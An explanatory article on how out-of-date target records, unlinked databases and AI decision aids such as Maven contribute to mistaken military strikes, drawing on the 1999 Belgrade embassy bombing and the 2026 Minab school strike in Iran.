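# Out-of-date knowledge in AI systems that support military targeting

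## How target records are made, checked and read by software

Armed forces keep databases of places they might one day attack. Each place has a target record of what it is, where it is and why forces may attack it. Analysts write many of these records in peacetime, and a record can stay in a war plan for years while soldiers move out of buildings and other people move in. A record is stale if it was once right but is now wrong because the world has changed. A record's currency is how well it matches the world when somebody uses it.

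People now often use these databases through software. A decision aid gathers, ranks or summarises information, but people decide on strikes. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted platform for combining data and managing targets, which the company Palantir builds. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. At that pace nobody will research each building from scratch, so the strikes depend heavily on what the records already contain and how old that information is.

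### From first sighting to strike

Outsiders can follow the American procedure in some detail because several of its manuals have become public. The main one is *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. The Joint Targeting School (2017) teaches the same steps in its student guide, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) later updated their general targeting doctrine to match. The procedure covers people, equipment, websites and organisations as well as buildings. Records of fixed sites can stay on file longest, so the example used here is an invented walled compound on the edge of a port town.

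In March 2014 a satellite photographs trucks unloading crates at a site. An analyst studies the picture alongside other reporting and concludes that the army is storing ammunition there. The day of the photograph is the observation date, which is the day the evidence for a record comes from, not the day anyone enters or reviews the record.

In June the analyst's office enters the compound in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the US military's long-standing intelligence database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages. The DIA is replacing MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but copying an old entry into the new database does not update the evidence behind it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the DIA's director expected MARS to be fully operational in 2025. The target date then slipped to early 2026, with MIDB to retire afterwards,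 according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*.

The entry for a building starts with an identification number, the coordinates of the site's centre and a numerical code for its function. Written statements then describe what the place looks like, what it does for the adversary and what would happen if the adversary lost it, and cite the sources for all this. The analyst also picks a confidence grade by hand, based on the evidence available at the time.

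Function is the most important of these fields. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the official definition of a target as an entity or object that "performs a function for the adversary". Walls, roofs and coordinates tend to stay the same for decades, and anyone can compare them with a photograph. Function is inferred from what people do inside, and it can change in a week without any change to the building. When a reviewer compares an old record with a new picture, nearly everything in the record may still be correct except the function, which was the reason the attack was justified.

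Vetting, the next step, checks whether the intelligence behind a target record is accurate. The DIA, the CIA and the agencies responsible for imagery and for intercepted signals each give a verdict. Validation then checks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the compound passes, it goes on the list of valid targets for a particular war plan.

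Once a target is on a list, the command is supposed to keep watching the site. Each command sets its own limit on how old the supporting intelligence may get, and a target that exceeds the limit should come off the list until the agencies have vetted it again. Before then, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for fresh vetting only when someone has observed a significant change in what the site does. If nobody is watching the site, a change there won't prompt new vetting before the age limit is reached.

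Suppose the army leaves the compound in 2017, and the health ministry opens a clinic in the main building in 2018. In 2022 a reviewer tidies the wording of the record. Each written statement begins with a "Date of Last Information", which the 2016 standards define as the date somebody created or revised the statement, although the name suggests the date of the evidence. The compound's description is therefore dated 2022, even though its photograph is from 2014.

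The manual's sample record, for an imaginary communications station, has a gap of this kind. Nearly every statement is dated 23 April 2012, yet the imagery agency's comment refers to a graphic from 5 July 2008. This is a teaching illustration, so one shouldn't read too much into it. The format also includes a separate entry for sources, with the date of each report, where a reader could find out how old the material is. But a hurried reader, or a program that takes only the date at the head of each statement, would see only the 2012 date.

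In 2026 a war begins, and planners retrieve the compound's existing target record. Staff choose a weapon and an exact aimpoint, and they estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction since replaced by a later edition, says the imagery for that estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver. This limit helps protect the neighbours, but a footnote says it does not oblige anyone to refresh the database. The same edition makes clear that identifying the target is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. The analyst can therefore use a recent image to measure the distance to the nearest houses and still assume that the compound is a depot. The commander approves the strike, and a missile is fired at the coordinates.

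### The no-strike list

The no-strike list names places that forces must not attack, such as schools, hospitals and embassies. It is stored in MIDB alongside the targets. Staff can produce a first version by searching the database for function codes, such as 43420 for medical clinics, 49610 for ordinary schools and 77612 for mosques. They then correct and extend it with reports from other government departments, allies and anyone else who knows the area. A command may also add a site before verifying it if leaving the site off would put it at risk.

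Whenever either list changes, the command must look for places that appear on both. Staff also check targets against the no-strike list at each level of command as nominations move up, and when new targets emerge during an operation.

This comparison catches a clinic that someone has entered as a clinic. It is much less useful for the compound, because both lists draw on the same function codes in the same database. The main building is still coded as an ammunition depot, so the search for code 43420 misses it, the no-strike list omits it, and the comparison finds no conflict. This is a circular check, meaning one that compares a record with a copy of itself and so cannot reveal the record's error. Finding the error requires information from a different source, such as a health ministry's register or a phone call from an aid organisation.

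An analyst might also create a new record for the clinic without noticing the old one for the depot, leaving one building with two entries under different numbers. Matching the lists by location, rather than by number, would expose the clash. The DIA's routine checks of no-strike entries include a search for such duplicates.

### What the software adds

The version of Maven that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was running in 2024 drew information from 179 sources, according to a count cited by CSIS. Object-detection programs label vehicles or buildings in images for a person to confirm. Other tools use language models, which answer questions in ordinary sentences and can summarise many reports at once.

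A language model is a program that continues text. In training, a computer runs the model over a large collection of writing and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts each next word well. These numbers come to encode facts as a by-product, because favouring "Paris" after "the capital of France is" improves the predictions. When training stops, the numbers stay fixed. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain nothing. Using the model does not add to the information it holds, so that information gets older until developers train the model further or replace it.

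On a given subject, the model's knowledge may be older than its knowledge cutoff suggests. Its effective cutoff is the date up to which its answers on that subject are current. If a dozen news stories described the port town's ammunition depot and one paragraph in a local paper announced the clinic, the training data contain much more about the depot, even if the knowledge cutoff is years after the clinic opened.

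The usual remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents or database entries and giving them to a model to answer from. Typically the software searches an index, a catalogue of the documents built in advance to make searching fast, and gives the model the best matches along with the user's question. The model can then use a report from yesterday, provided the index already includes it. A system can also query the live database, which avoids the index's delay, but the entry itself may still be old. One of Maven's tools works on documents that users upload, so its material is as old as the files they choose.

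By now the compound has collected several dates. Say an officer asks a decision aid about it in May 2026:

| Date | What it marks | The compound |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | What is true on the day of the decision | A clinic, open since 2018 |
| Observation date | When the evidence comes from | March 2014 |
| Entry or last review | When somebody last saved the record | June 2014, then 2022 |
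| Index refresh | When the search software last copied the record | Last night |
| Knowledge cutoff | When the model's training data end | Mid-2025 |

The most recent date in the table is the least informative. A screen could truthfully display "updated last night" above a sentence that rests on a twelve-year-old photograph. To judge whether the compound is still a depot, a reader needs the observation date, because the record contains no evidence about anything that happened there after March 2014. Even a new observation helps only if it bears on the building's function, which a picture of an unchanged roof would not.

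### Four ways to be out of date

People use "outdated data" for several different faults, and they call for different repairs. The compound can illustrate four.

The simplest case of out-of-date knowledge is a stale target record. For example, an entry may still describe a site as a depot when its use has changed and nobody has looked at it since 2014. The software retrieves the right entry and the model summarises it faithfully, but the officer gets a wrong answer. Because the software worked as its makers intended, only a new look at the site would help.

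A stale no-strike list can do harm even after that repair. Suppose an analyst does look in 2023, finds that the database now lists the building as a clinic, and the compound comes off the target list. But the command saved its no-strike list as a map overlay in 2021 and has not rerun the search. A warehouse next door does hold missiles. The staff planning that strike load the old overlay, see no protected site within range of the blast, and choose too large a bomb.

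Sometimes people in the organisation have the right information, but it isn't in the authoritative database. Say an analyst recognises the clinic in 2020 and pins a note to the map in a separate analysis tool. Colleagues who open the tool can read the note, but MIDB still lists the building as a depot. The missing step is write-back, which means passing a correction made in one system to the authoritative database. Even when everyone follows the rules, this isn't automatic, because only the office responsible for a building's record can change it, and everyone else has to file a change request and wait. Buying more satellite imagery would waste money in this case, because someone in the organisation already knows the building is a clinic.

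The last fault is in the language model. Every database is now correct, but the assistant answers the officer's question without fetching the entry, or fetches something irrelevant. The model then relies on its training data, where the dozen old news stories outweigh the one paragraph, and describes an ammunition depot. Correcting the database again would not help. Forcing a lookup would fix the fault, and a newer model might also fix it.

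In the case that has drawn most attention, the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, published accounts point to an outdated target record and the lack of a link for sending corrections back to the database. Both faults can occur without a language model or any software newer than a database. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes DIA data that still labelled the school as part of a military base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a tool that was not linked to the target database. Common Dreams, citing CNN's sources, reports that senior officers had also been warned that the intelligence behind the target list was years old.

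## The 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade and other earlier cases

American officials had to explain a failure of this kind in public 27 years before Minab. Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade. The crew had orders to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that handled military purchases. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and injured about 20 embassy staff.

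The longest official explanation is *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17* (Pickering, 1999), delivered in Beijing. It attributes the bombing to three failures: an intelligence officer put the directorate in the wrong place, the databases had the embassy in the wrong place, and the reviewers noticed neither mistake. In July, the director of the CIA and the deputy secretary of defense gave a House committee much the same account and added some details. All three men spoke for the US government, which had dropped the bombs, and China rejected their explanation.

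### How the directorate ended up on the wrong building

CIA officers began considering the directorate as a target in March 1999. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April they looked at three maps, none of which showed the directorate. The main one, an American map from 1997, also had no street numbers, according to the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999).

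An officer estimated the target's position from three buildings with known addresses, the Hyatt and Intercontinental hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, which all stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the street numbers would match at both ends of each line. This only works if parallel streets are numbered the same way, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and if the numbering continues when a street changes its name. Pickering conceded that several of these assumptions were false. The army teaches the technique for finding the rough position of distant objects. Here it led the officer to a building about 300 metres from the intended target.

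An estimate like this might have done no harm if everyone had known it was an estimate. Tenet (1999), in *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, testified that three CIA meetings reviewed the proposed target and that nobody presented or questioned the method used to locate it. The package sent to the military contained no warning about the location. Hamre (1999), in *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, told the same committee that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had described the technique. These officers normally took a target's position as given and, at the approval stage, considered its military value and the risk to its surroundings.

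Tenet said that the CIA did not normally assemble target packages with coordinates on its own and had no written procedure for doing so. A New York Times investigation in April 2000 traced the proposal to the agency's Counter-Proliferation Division, a small office concerned with the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to a summary by the American media watchdog FAIR, the Times reported that an analyst there downloaded a targeting form from a Pentagon computer and filled it in, which made the proposal look more advanced than it was.

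### Where the databases had the embassy

The embassy had moved from Old Belgrade to New Belgrade in 1996, a distance of about four miles. Pickering and Tenet described what the various sources showed:

| Source | Where it placed the Chinese embassy |
|---|---|
| Commercial map, 1989 | Older than the move |
| Commercial map, 1996 | At neither site |
| US government map, 1997 | At the old site, with an unnamed building at the new one |
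| Intelligence and military databases, including the no-strike list | At the old site |
| A 1997 report in US files | At the correct address |
| Belgrade phone book and diplomatic list | At the correct address |

American diplomats had visited the new building, and some CIA and Defense Department employees knew where it was. Three days after the bombing, officials said they had searched their message files and found no report of the move. By June investigators had found the 1997 report. Tenet said it was about something else, and nobody had copied the address into the database.

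Belgrade therefore combines two of the faults that the invented compound illustrated. The no-strike list stayed stale because the information about the move never got into the authoritative databases, although people in the government knew about it. The target record, which put the directorate in this building, was wrong from the day somebody made it rather than stale.

Nobody updated the embassy's entry for three years. Tenet explained that the databases exist to catalogue targets. Military sites got the most attention because they endanger American forces, and foreign embassies got little. The US embassy was an exception, since planners might have to evacuate it. Managers also tended to cut database work first when staff were short, and people in the agencies considered it dull and thankless.

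I suspect that feedback made this worse.

If an air-defence battery is missing from a database, it may fire at an aircraft, and somebody will then add it. An error in an embassy's recorded address has no visible effect until a bomb falls near the embassy.

Tenet knew about the neglect before the bombing. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reported for United Press International that Tenet had issued a secret strategy paper in March 1999 calling for "accurate and current databases". Tenet told the committee that the total budget mattered less than how the agencies used it, because for too long they had moved people from basic upkeep to current operations.

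### Checks that could not find the mistake

In late April the proposal went to military staffs in Europe and at the Pentagon. Staff at US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that analysts at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) had entered in the database. Both sets came from the same estimate, so they matched. Pickering and Tenet each called this process circular. The comparison might have caught a typing error, but it could not have shown that the directorate was somewhere else.

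Staff then looked for protected places nearby. A week after the bombing, in a message to his workforce that the CIA (1999) later released, Tenet said that the databases of the DIA, NIMA and European Command all lacked the embassy's correct location. Checking a second or third database added very little because, as Pickering said, the government had not built its target and no-strike databases independently, and the old address had spread from one to another.

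Satellite pictures didn't help either. Analysts saw no flags or seals. They expected a large fenced compound, and both the embassy and the directorate fitted that description, according to Garamone (1999), in *Cohen: Accidental Embassy Bombing Won't Halt Allied Force*, a report by the military's press service. But a senior intelligence official told the New York Times that any imagery expert should have seen that the building looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government office.

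The reviewers did not consult people who knew the city. Analysts on the CIA's Balkans task force followed the electronic discussion of the target but did not directly take part. They later maintained, in the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), that they had no special knowledge to correct the mistake. Pickering added that the target package should have had a further review outside the Defense Department but never got one.

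### What the old data did and did not cause

The officer had the right address but inferred the wrong location from street numbers, so out-of-date data did not cause the initial error. The out-of-date entry mattered later, when staff searched for protected sites near the coordinates. An official at the Pentagon briefing said that if the database had been correct, the search would have returned the Chinese embassy, and someone would have looked up its exact position and found that it was the target. The same official said that cross-checks regularly led planners to drop targets, so the procedure could work when its data were good.

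Pickering also concluded that reviewers with accurate databases would have recognised and corrected the mistake. Tenet went further and testified that the misidentification itself "would not have occurred". This seems too strong, because the officer wasn't looking for the embassy and could have misread the street numbers even if the databases had listed its correct location. Tenet's claim is easier to defend if it covers the error in the 1997 map as well as those in the databases, because an officer who saw "Chinese embassy" printed on the building would presumably have tried again to locate the target. But Tenet thought that people were making too much of the map.

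A correct no-strike list would have helped only because the wrong building was an embassy. A reporter at the briefing pointed out that it could have been a hospital or something else. A current list should have protected a hospital too, but not an ordinary block of flats, which has no entry on such a list. If the officer had made the same error with a block of flats, the target could have passed every check even with current data.

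### The officer who doubted the location

One intelligence officer, who came across the proposal by chance, remembered seeing separate information a few years earlier that placed the directorate a block away. His information was older than the target package but correct, because the directorate had not moved.

Accounts differ on when he began asking questions. Pickering said early in the process, while Tenet said very late. According to FAIR's summary of the Times investigation, he called a NIMA official eight days before the strike, and the official tried but failed to arrange a meeting with the analyst behind the proposal. NIMA later gave him six more pictures of the building, which persuaded him that it was not the directorate.

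According to Tenet's testimony, the officer phoned the task force headquarters in Naples on Tuesday 4 May and told the person responsible for the target that the directorate was a block from the marked position. That evening he found more evidence for this, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for training on 6 and 7 May. He did not know that the directorate was already on the target list.

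When he returned to his office on Friday afternoon, he learned that the strike was due that night. He couldn't reach the person he had spoken to on Tuesday. A second officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters, but people in Europe said they understood him to mean that it still belonged to the directorate and was still a legitimate target. Nobody in these conversations suspected that the building was an embassy.

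Managers who might have stopped the strike never heard about the problem. None of the official accounts mentions a rule for putting a target on hold when someone challenged its location. In October, the CIA's accountability board was still asking why one employee had not raised his concerns and why no supervisor had been told about another conversation on the day of the bombing. The board's questions appear in the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), with most of the names blacked out.

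In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and warned or reprimanded six others, according to the Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000). A lawyer for one of the employees said they were scapegoats and that the system was at fault.

### Was the attack deliberate?

In the autumn of 1999 the London Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken reported that the United States had bombed the Chinese embassy on purpose, because it was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. Their sources were unnamed NATO officers, mostly European. One, who had monitored Yugoslav broadcasts from Macedonia, said the signals stopped for 24 hours after NATO bombed President Milosevic's residence on 23 April, according to The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO*. If true, this gave NATO a reason to look for another transmitter, but it is weak evidence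 that anyone ordered an attack on an embassy. The British government denied the story, and in December a minister told the House of Lords (1999) that the bombing was a tragic accident.

China did not accept that the bombing was an accident. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) argues that the United States must have known where the embassy was, and that it knew the layout of Belgrade's foreign missions in general. It also argues that it made no sense to find a bombing target with a method meant for soldiers in the field, that American target databases were updated often and kept targets apart from protected sites, and that it was inconceivable that every stage of review had failed. After the CIA punished its staff, the ministry added that the embassy had unmistakable symbols and looked completely different from the directorate.

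The first objection is partly right, since many American officials knew where the embassy was. But what some officials in a government know doesn't always reach the others. In the American account, diplomats knew the address and the people choosing targets never asked them. The American and Chinese governments contradict each other about the databases.

The New York Times investigation found no evidence of a deliberate attack. The paper interviewed more than 30 officials in Washington and Europe, and its reporter, Steven Lee Myers, called the sequence of mistakes bizarre. The paper's foreign editor told FAIR that he could understand why the Chinese thought the bombing was deliberate. FAIR noted that the article did not identify any of its unnamed sources as European, so the paper may not have spoken to the kind of officer behind the Observer story. Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000)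 reported that William Arkin, a military analyst and critic of the air campaign, also concluded that the CIA had blundered.

An accident is much more likely on this evidence. Two internal documents, Tenet's message to his staff and the accountability board's questions, treat the bombing as a mistake about a location. They can't rule out a plot that the plotters hid from their colleagues. But the case for a plot rests largely on the accounts of anonymous officers, while named witnesses, dated phone calls and an error that anyone can retrace on a map support the accidental explanation. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

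### The promised reforms

Defense Secretary William Cohen announced three changes on 10 May. The State Department would tell the intelligence agencies whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened. The agencies would tighten their procedures for developing targets and updating maps. The DIA and NIMA would set up a way to quickly correct the databases of no-strike sites. Pickering said in June that the United States would also ask other governments and interested organisations to help locate places of concern.

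Asking outsiders is the most direct remedy for the circular check. The reporting duty is narrower. It covered embassies, and none of these officials named an office that would have to report when a school or clinic opened.

Hamre addressed the original error by suggesting that target folders could describe how the analyst had located the site, with stricter standards for city offices than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise from above. He presented this as one possible remedy and promised firm recommendations later that summer. Tenet similarly wanted anyone proposing a target in a city to state how confident they were in its location, and on what evidence.

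Tenet said it was impossible to keep the databases current for cities around the world. The officials at the Pentagon briefing agreed, but one of them said that each time staff picked a target, they could recheck the data for the area immediately around it without first updating the data for the whole city.

### Other strikes that went wrong

Hamre said that over the whole campaign NATO had attacked more than 900 targets and caused unintended damage on 30 occasions. In ten of these, the weapons damaged the intended target and also killed civilians. Human error led to the wrong target in three, and faulty hardware caused two. The embassy strike was another, and investigators had not yet explained the other 14. To Hamre's knowledge, the embassy strike was the only case in which a legitimate target had been matched to the wrong building, but this was provisional because 14 cases were still unexplained.

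One of the ten involved a railway bridge. A passenger train sped onto it as a guided bomb was homing in. The bridge was the intended target and its record was correct, so this was none of the four faults. The view of an empty bridge went out of date within seconds, and updating a database would not have helped.

In the later air war against the Islamic State, too, civilians often died after entering a target area when a weapon was already on its way. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, examined 1,311 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, and in more than half of those, one or two civilians died this way.

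In other cases people misread what they were watching. In Ramadi in November 2015, American forces saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position and struck the building. A military review found that the object was a person of small stature, a child, who died in the strike. In Mosul in January 2017, a ground controller and an aircrew watched armed men around a building and attacked it. Three families were inside, and eight civilians died. Neither case shows any of the four faults. The observations were minutes old at most, so an observation date would have been accurate but would not have revealed the mistake.

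The way the military checked itself afterwards still resembles Belgrade. The command that approved a strike often also investigated it. Khan found that reviewers regularly dismissed reports of deaths because the video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to tell. Reviewers interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. Times reporters who went to the sites often heard accounts that differed starkly from what the military had concluded from the air.

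## The 2026 school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The target record still described the building as military years after it had become a school. Its location was correct, unlike in the Belgrade record, which had put a military agency in the wrong place.

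The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Satellite pictures and survivors' accounts are good evidence about the school itself, but nearly everything the public knows about the American record comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The building and its record

In 2013 the building was still part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that Iran maintains alongside its regular army. A fence between the base and the school went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Gizmodo, which cites the New York Times. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, also reports that the site was walled off and in use as a school by 2016.

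The change was visible in satellite images. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the school had its own entrances, a playground and painted sports markings. Evan Hill, a Washington Post reporter, pointed out that colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings. The satellite evidence is the most solid part of the story because anyone with archived images can check it.

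The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building as a target and passed the label on to Central Command. Gizmodo reports that in March investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information had been passed on, and that they were also looking at the agency that examines satellite images for the military.

An analyst had already flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the target database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that officials reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. Bloomberg's sources also said that some analysts had noticed the school but that the information never reached the main database. Two news organisations therefore describe the same failure to get corrections into the main database. This is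 decent support, although both rely on unnamed officials and may have spoken to some of the same people.

The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, which dates it to early 2019. Imagery from then was recent enough to show the school. The wall had been up for at least two years, the murals were visible from space, and an analyst had already noticed the school or was about to.

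The seven years might instead be counted back from an earlier review. If somebody revalidated the target in 2020, for example, a seven-year-old image would date from 2013, when the building still belonged to the base. It is unclear from public accounts which reading is right, and the remedy depends on the answer. A strict limit on the age of imagery would have ruled out a picture from 2013. If the picture was from 2019, the limit would have helped only if the reviewer of the newer image had asked what the building was used for, rather than whether it was still standing.

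In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) calls the changes in the imagery subtle. The UN investigators who later examined the strike called the school clearly identifiable. Both descriptions could be fair, because someone checking whether the base is still there could easily overlook a playground and murals that they would easily recognise if asked whether the site was a school.

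There were more chances to catch the error just before the war. Albergotti, who draws on interviews with former military leaders, writes that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners select in advance. It was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison before the Minab strike.

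It is also unclear whether the target went through formal vetting. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but the Los Angeles Times describes vetting as an optional further step. One former senior intelligence official told the paper that a commander could not conceivably skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but this describes what a commander ought to do. Either the agencies vetted the target and approved a record that an analyst had already contradicted, or the strike went ahead on the command's own review. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the paper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

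Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site either. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

### The morning of 28 February

The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When the war began that morning, the authorities announced that the school was closed, and staff started calling parents. Many families had 30 minutes or less between the first notice and the strike, according to Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian deaths in air wars. Teachers stayed with the children whose parents had not yet arrived.

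Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher, was in the yard with her preschoolers at about 11:16 when a missile hit the school steps. She said a second missile hit the building less than a minute later. An Iranian news site put the first explosion at 11:20, and reports appeared on social media shortly after 11:30. The two-story building, with boys downstairs and girls upstairs, collapsed almost completely.

A Red Crescent doctor gave a slightly different account. He said that after the first explosion the principal moved pupils into the prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second missile then hit that room. All this is hard to fit into less than a minute. A surviving pupil recalled teachers promising to call parents before the first missile hit, so the doctor, who was repeating what he had heard or pieced together, may have had the order of events wrong. But the witnesses agree that there were two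 explosions at the school.

Other sources count three strikes. A spokesman for Iran's Education Ministry said the school was attacked three times, and the Los Angeles Times also reported three strikes. Just Security counts three missiles too, but says they struck "the compound", which might include more than the school building. One missile may have landed just outside the building, which would reconcile most of the counts, but nobody has shown that this happened.

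### How many people died

Within hours of the strike, Iranian state television reported 40 deaths. The reported toll rose to 168 over the next few days and then to at least 175. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, attributed the last figure to Iranian state media on 11 March.

In April, Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab County, announced that detailed investigations, including DNA tests, had reduced the death toll from 168 to 156. He listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Iranian officials had good reason to keep the higher number, so I would give his lower one more weight than the earlier announcements.

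Airwars checked the prosecutor's account independently. Its rules require independent sources for names supplied by a government, and its researchers searched dozens of sources to identify the dead. They also reconstructed family trees so that the list could group siblings and connect children with parents who died in the same strike. By 8 October they had identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. At least 95 other people were wounded.

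The UN mission's figures are almost the same. EconoTimes reports that the mission counted 157 deaths in Minab. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives a combined total of at least 178 deaths for Minab and a second strike. The second strike killed 22, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. Middle East Eye quotes the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman using the older figure of 168.

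| Source | Missiles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least two | At least 157, including 123 children |
| UN mission, as EconoTimes reports it | Two | 157, including 123 children |
| Prosecutor of Minab, April 2026 | No figure | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Iranian foreign ministry, in Middle East Eye | Two | 168 |
| Iranian Education Ministry, in Airwars | Three | 149 pupils, as of 1 March |
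| Just Security | Three | At least 165 |

The prosecutor's list of the dead has 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils. Many reports still repeat an early error, describing a girls' school and saying that most of the dead were girls. The chair of the UN mission said the same in March, according to UN News (2026).

### What the United States has acknowledged

On 7 March, President Trump told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran". He offered no evidence, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

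Iranian state media then displayed fragments of a missile near the ruins. Experts who examined the pictures for the New York Times and CNN found parts consistent with a Tomahawk, but TIME (2026) could not confirm where the fragments had been found. The fragments alone would prove little, since a government trying to blame the United States could have brought them from somewhere else. The video is much harder to dismiss. The Pentagon had also published footage of its warships firing Tomahawks at Iran that day. Trump responded by suggesting that another country could have fired the missile.

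Two days later, officials told The New York Times (2026) that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. The Washington Post's sources said the same day that the school had been on an American target list. According to AP (2026), an official familiar with the investigation later said that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, which would mean it had that evidence while the president was blaming Iran.

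The closest thing to an official admission came from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Airwars describes his statement slightly differently, as linking the attack to US strikes on the IRGC base. It also notes that as of June the United States had still not officially admitted harming civilians.

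Cooper was much firmer about other places. The New York Times had documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran. Another Airwars (2026) entry records that he flatly denied American munitions had anything to do with 38 of the 39 cases, all except Minab. He would presumably have denied that one too if he could.

The formal inquiry started in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military delayed a separate intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date and gave him until 26 October to answer.

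Two days after Crow's letter, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a summary by a small outlet hostile to the administration. The Pentagon does not appear to have released anything by early December.

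### What part did AI play?

Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the US military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in Iran. This doesn't establish whether any of them had a role in choosing the school. In March the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had, according to Democracy Now!, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth with questions about the use of AI in the strikes.

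The first detailed answer was that people were to blame. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The base in Minab was a known, fixed target. Analysts had put it on a list long before, other analysts had missed the school or failed to record it, and reviewers had missed the changes in the pictures. Officials told the New York Times much the same, calling the strike "human error in wartime". Lindsay (2026), in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, also blames human intelligence work and compares the strike with Belgrade.

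This account is right only if the building was recorded as a military site before Maven handled it. According to all the reporting, it was. But Maven must also have made no real difference afterwards, meaning that the site would have been struck anyway and that its reviewers were as careful as they would have been without the software.

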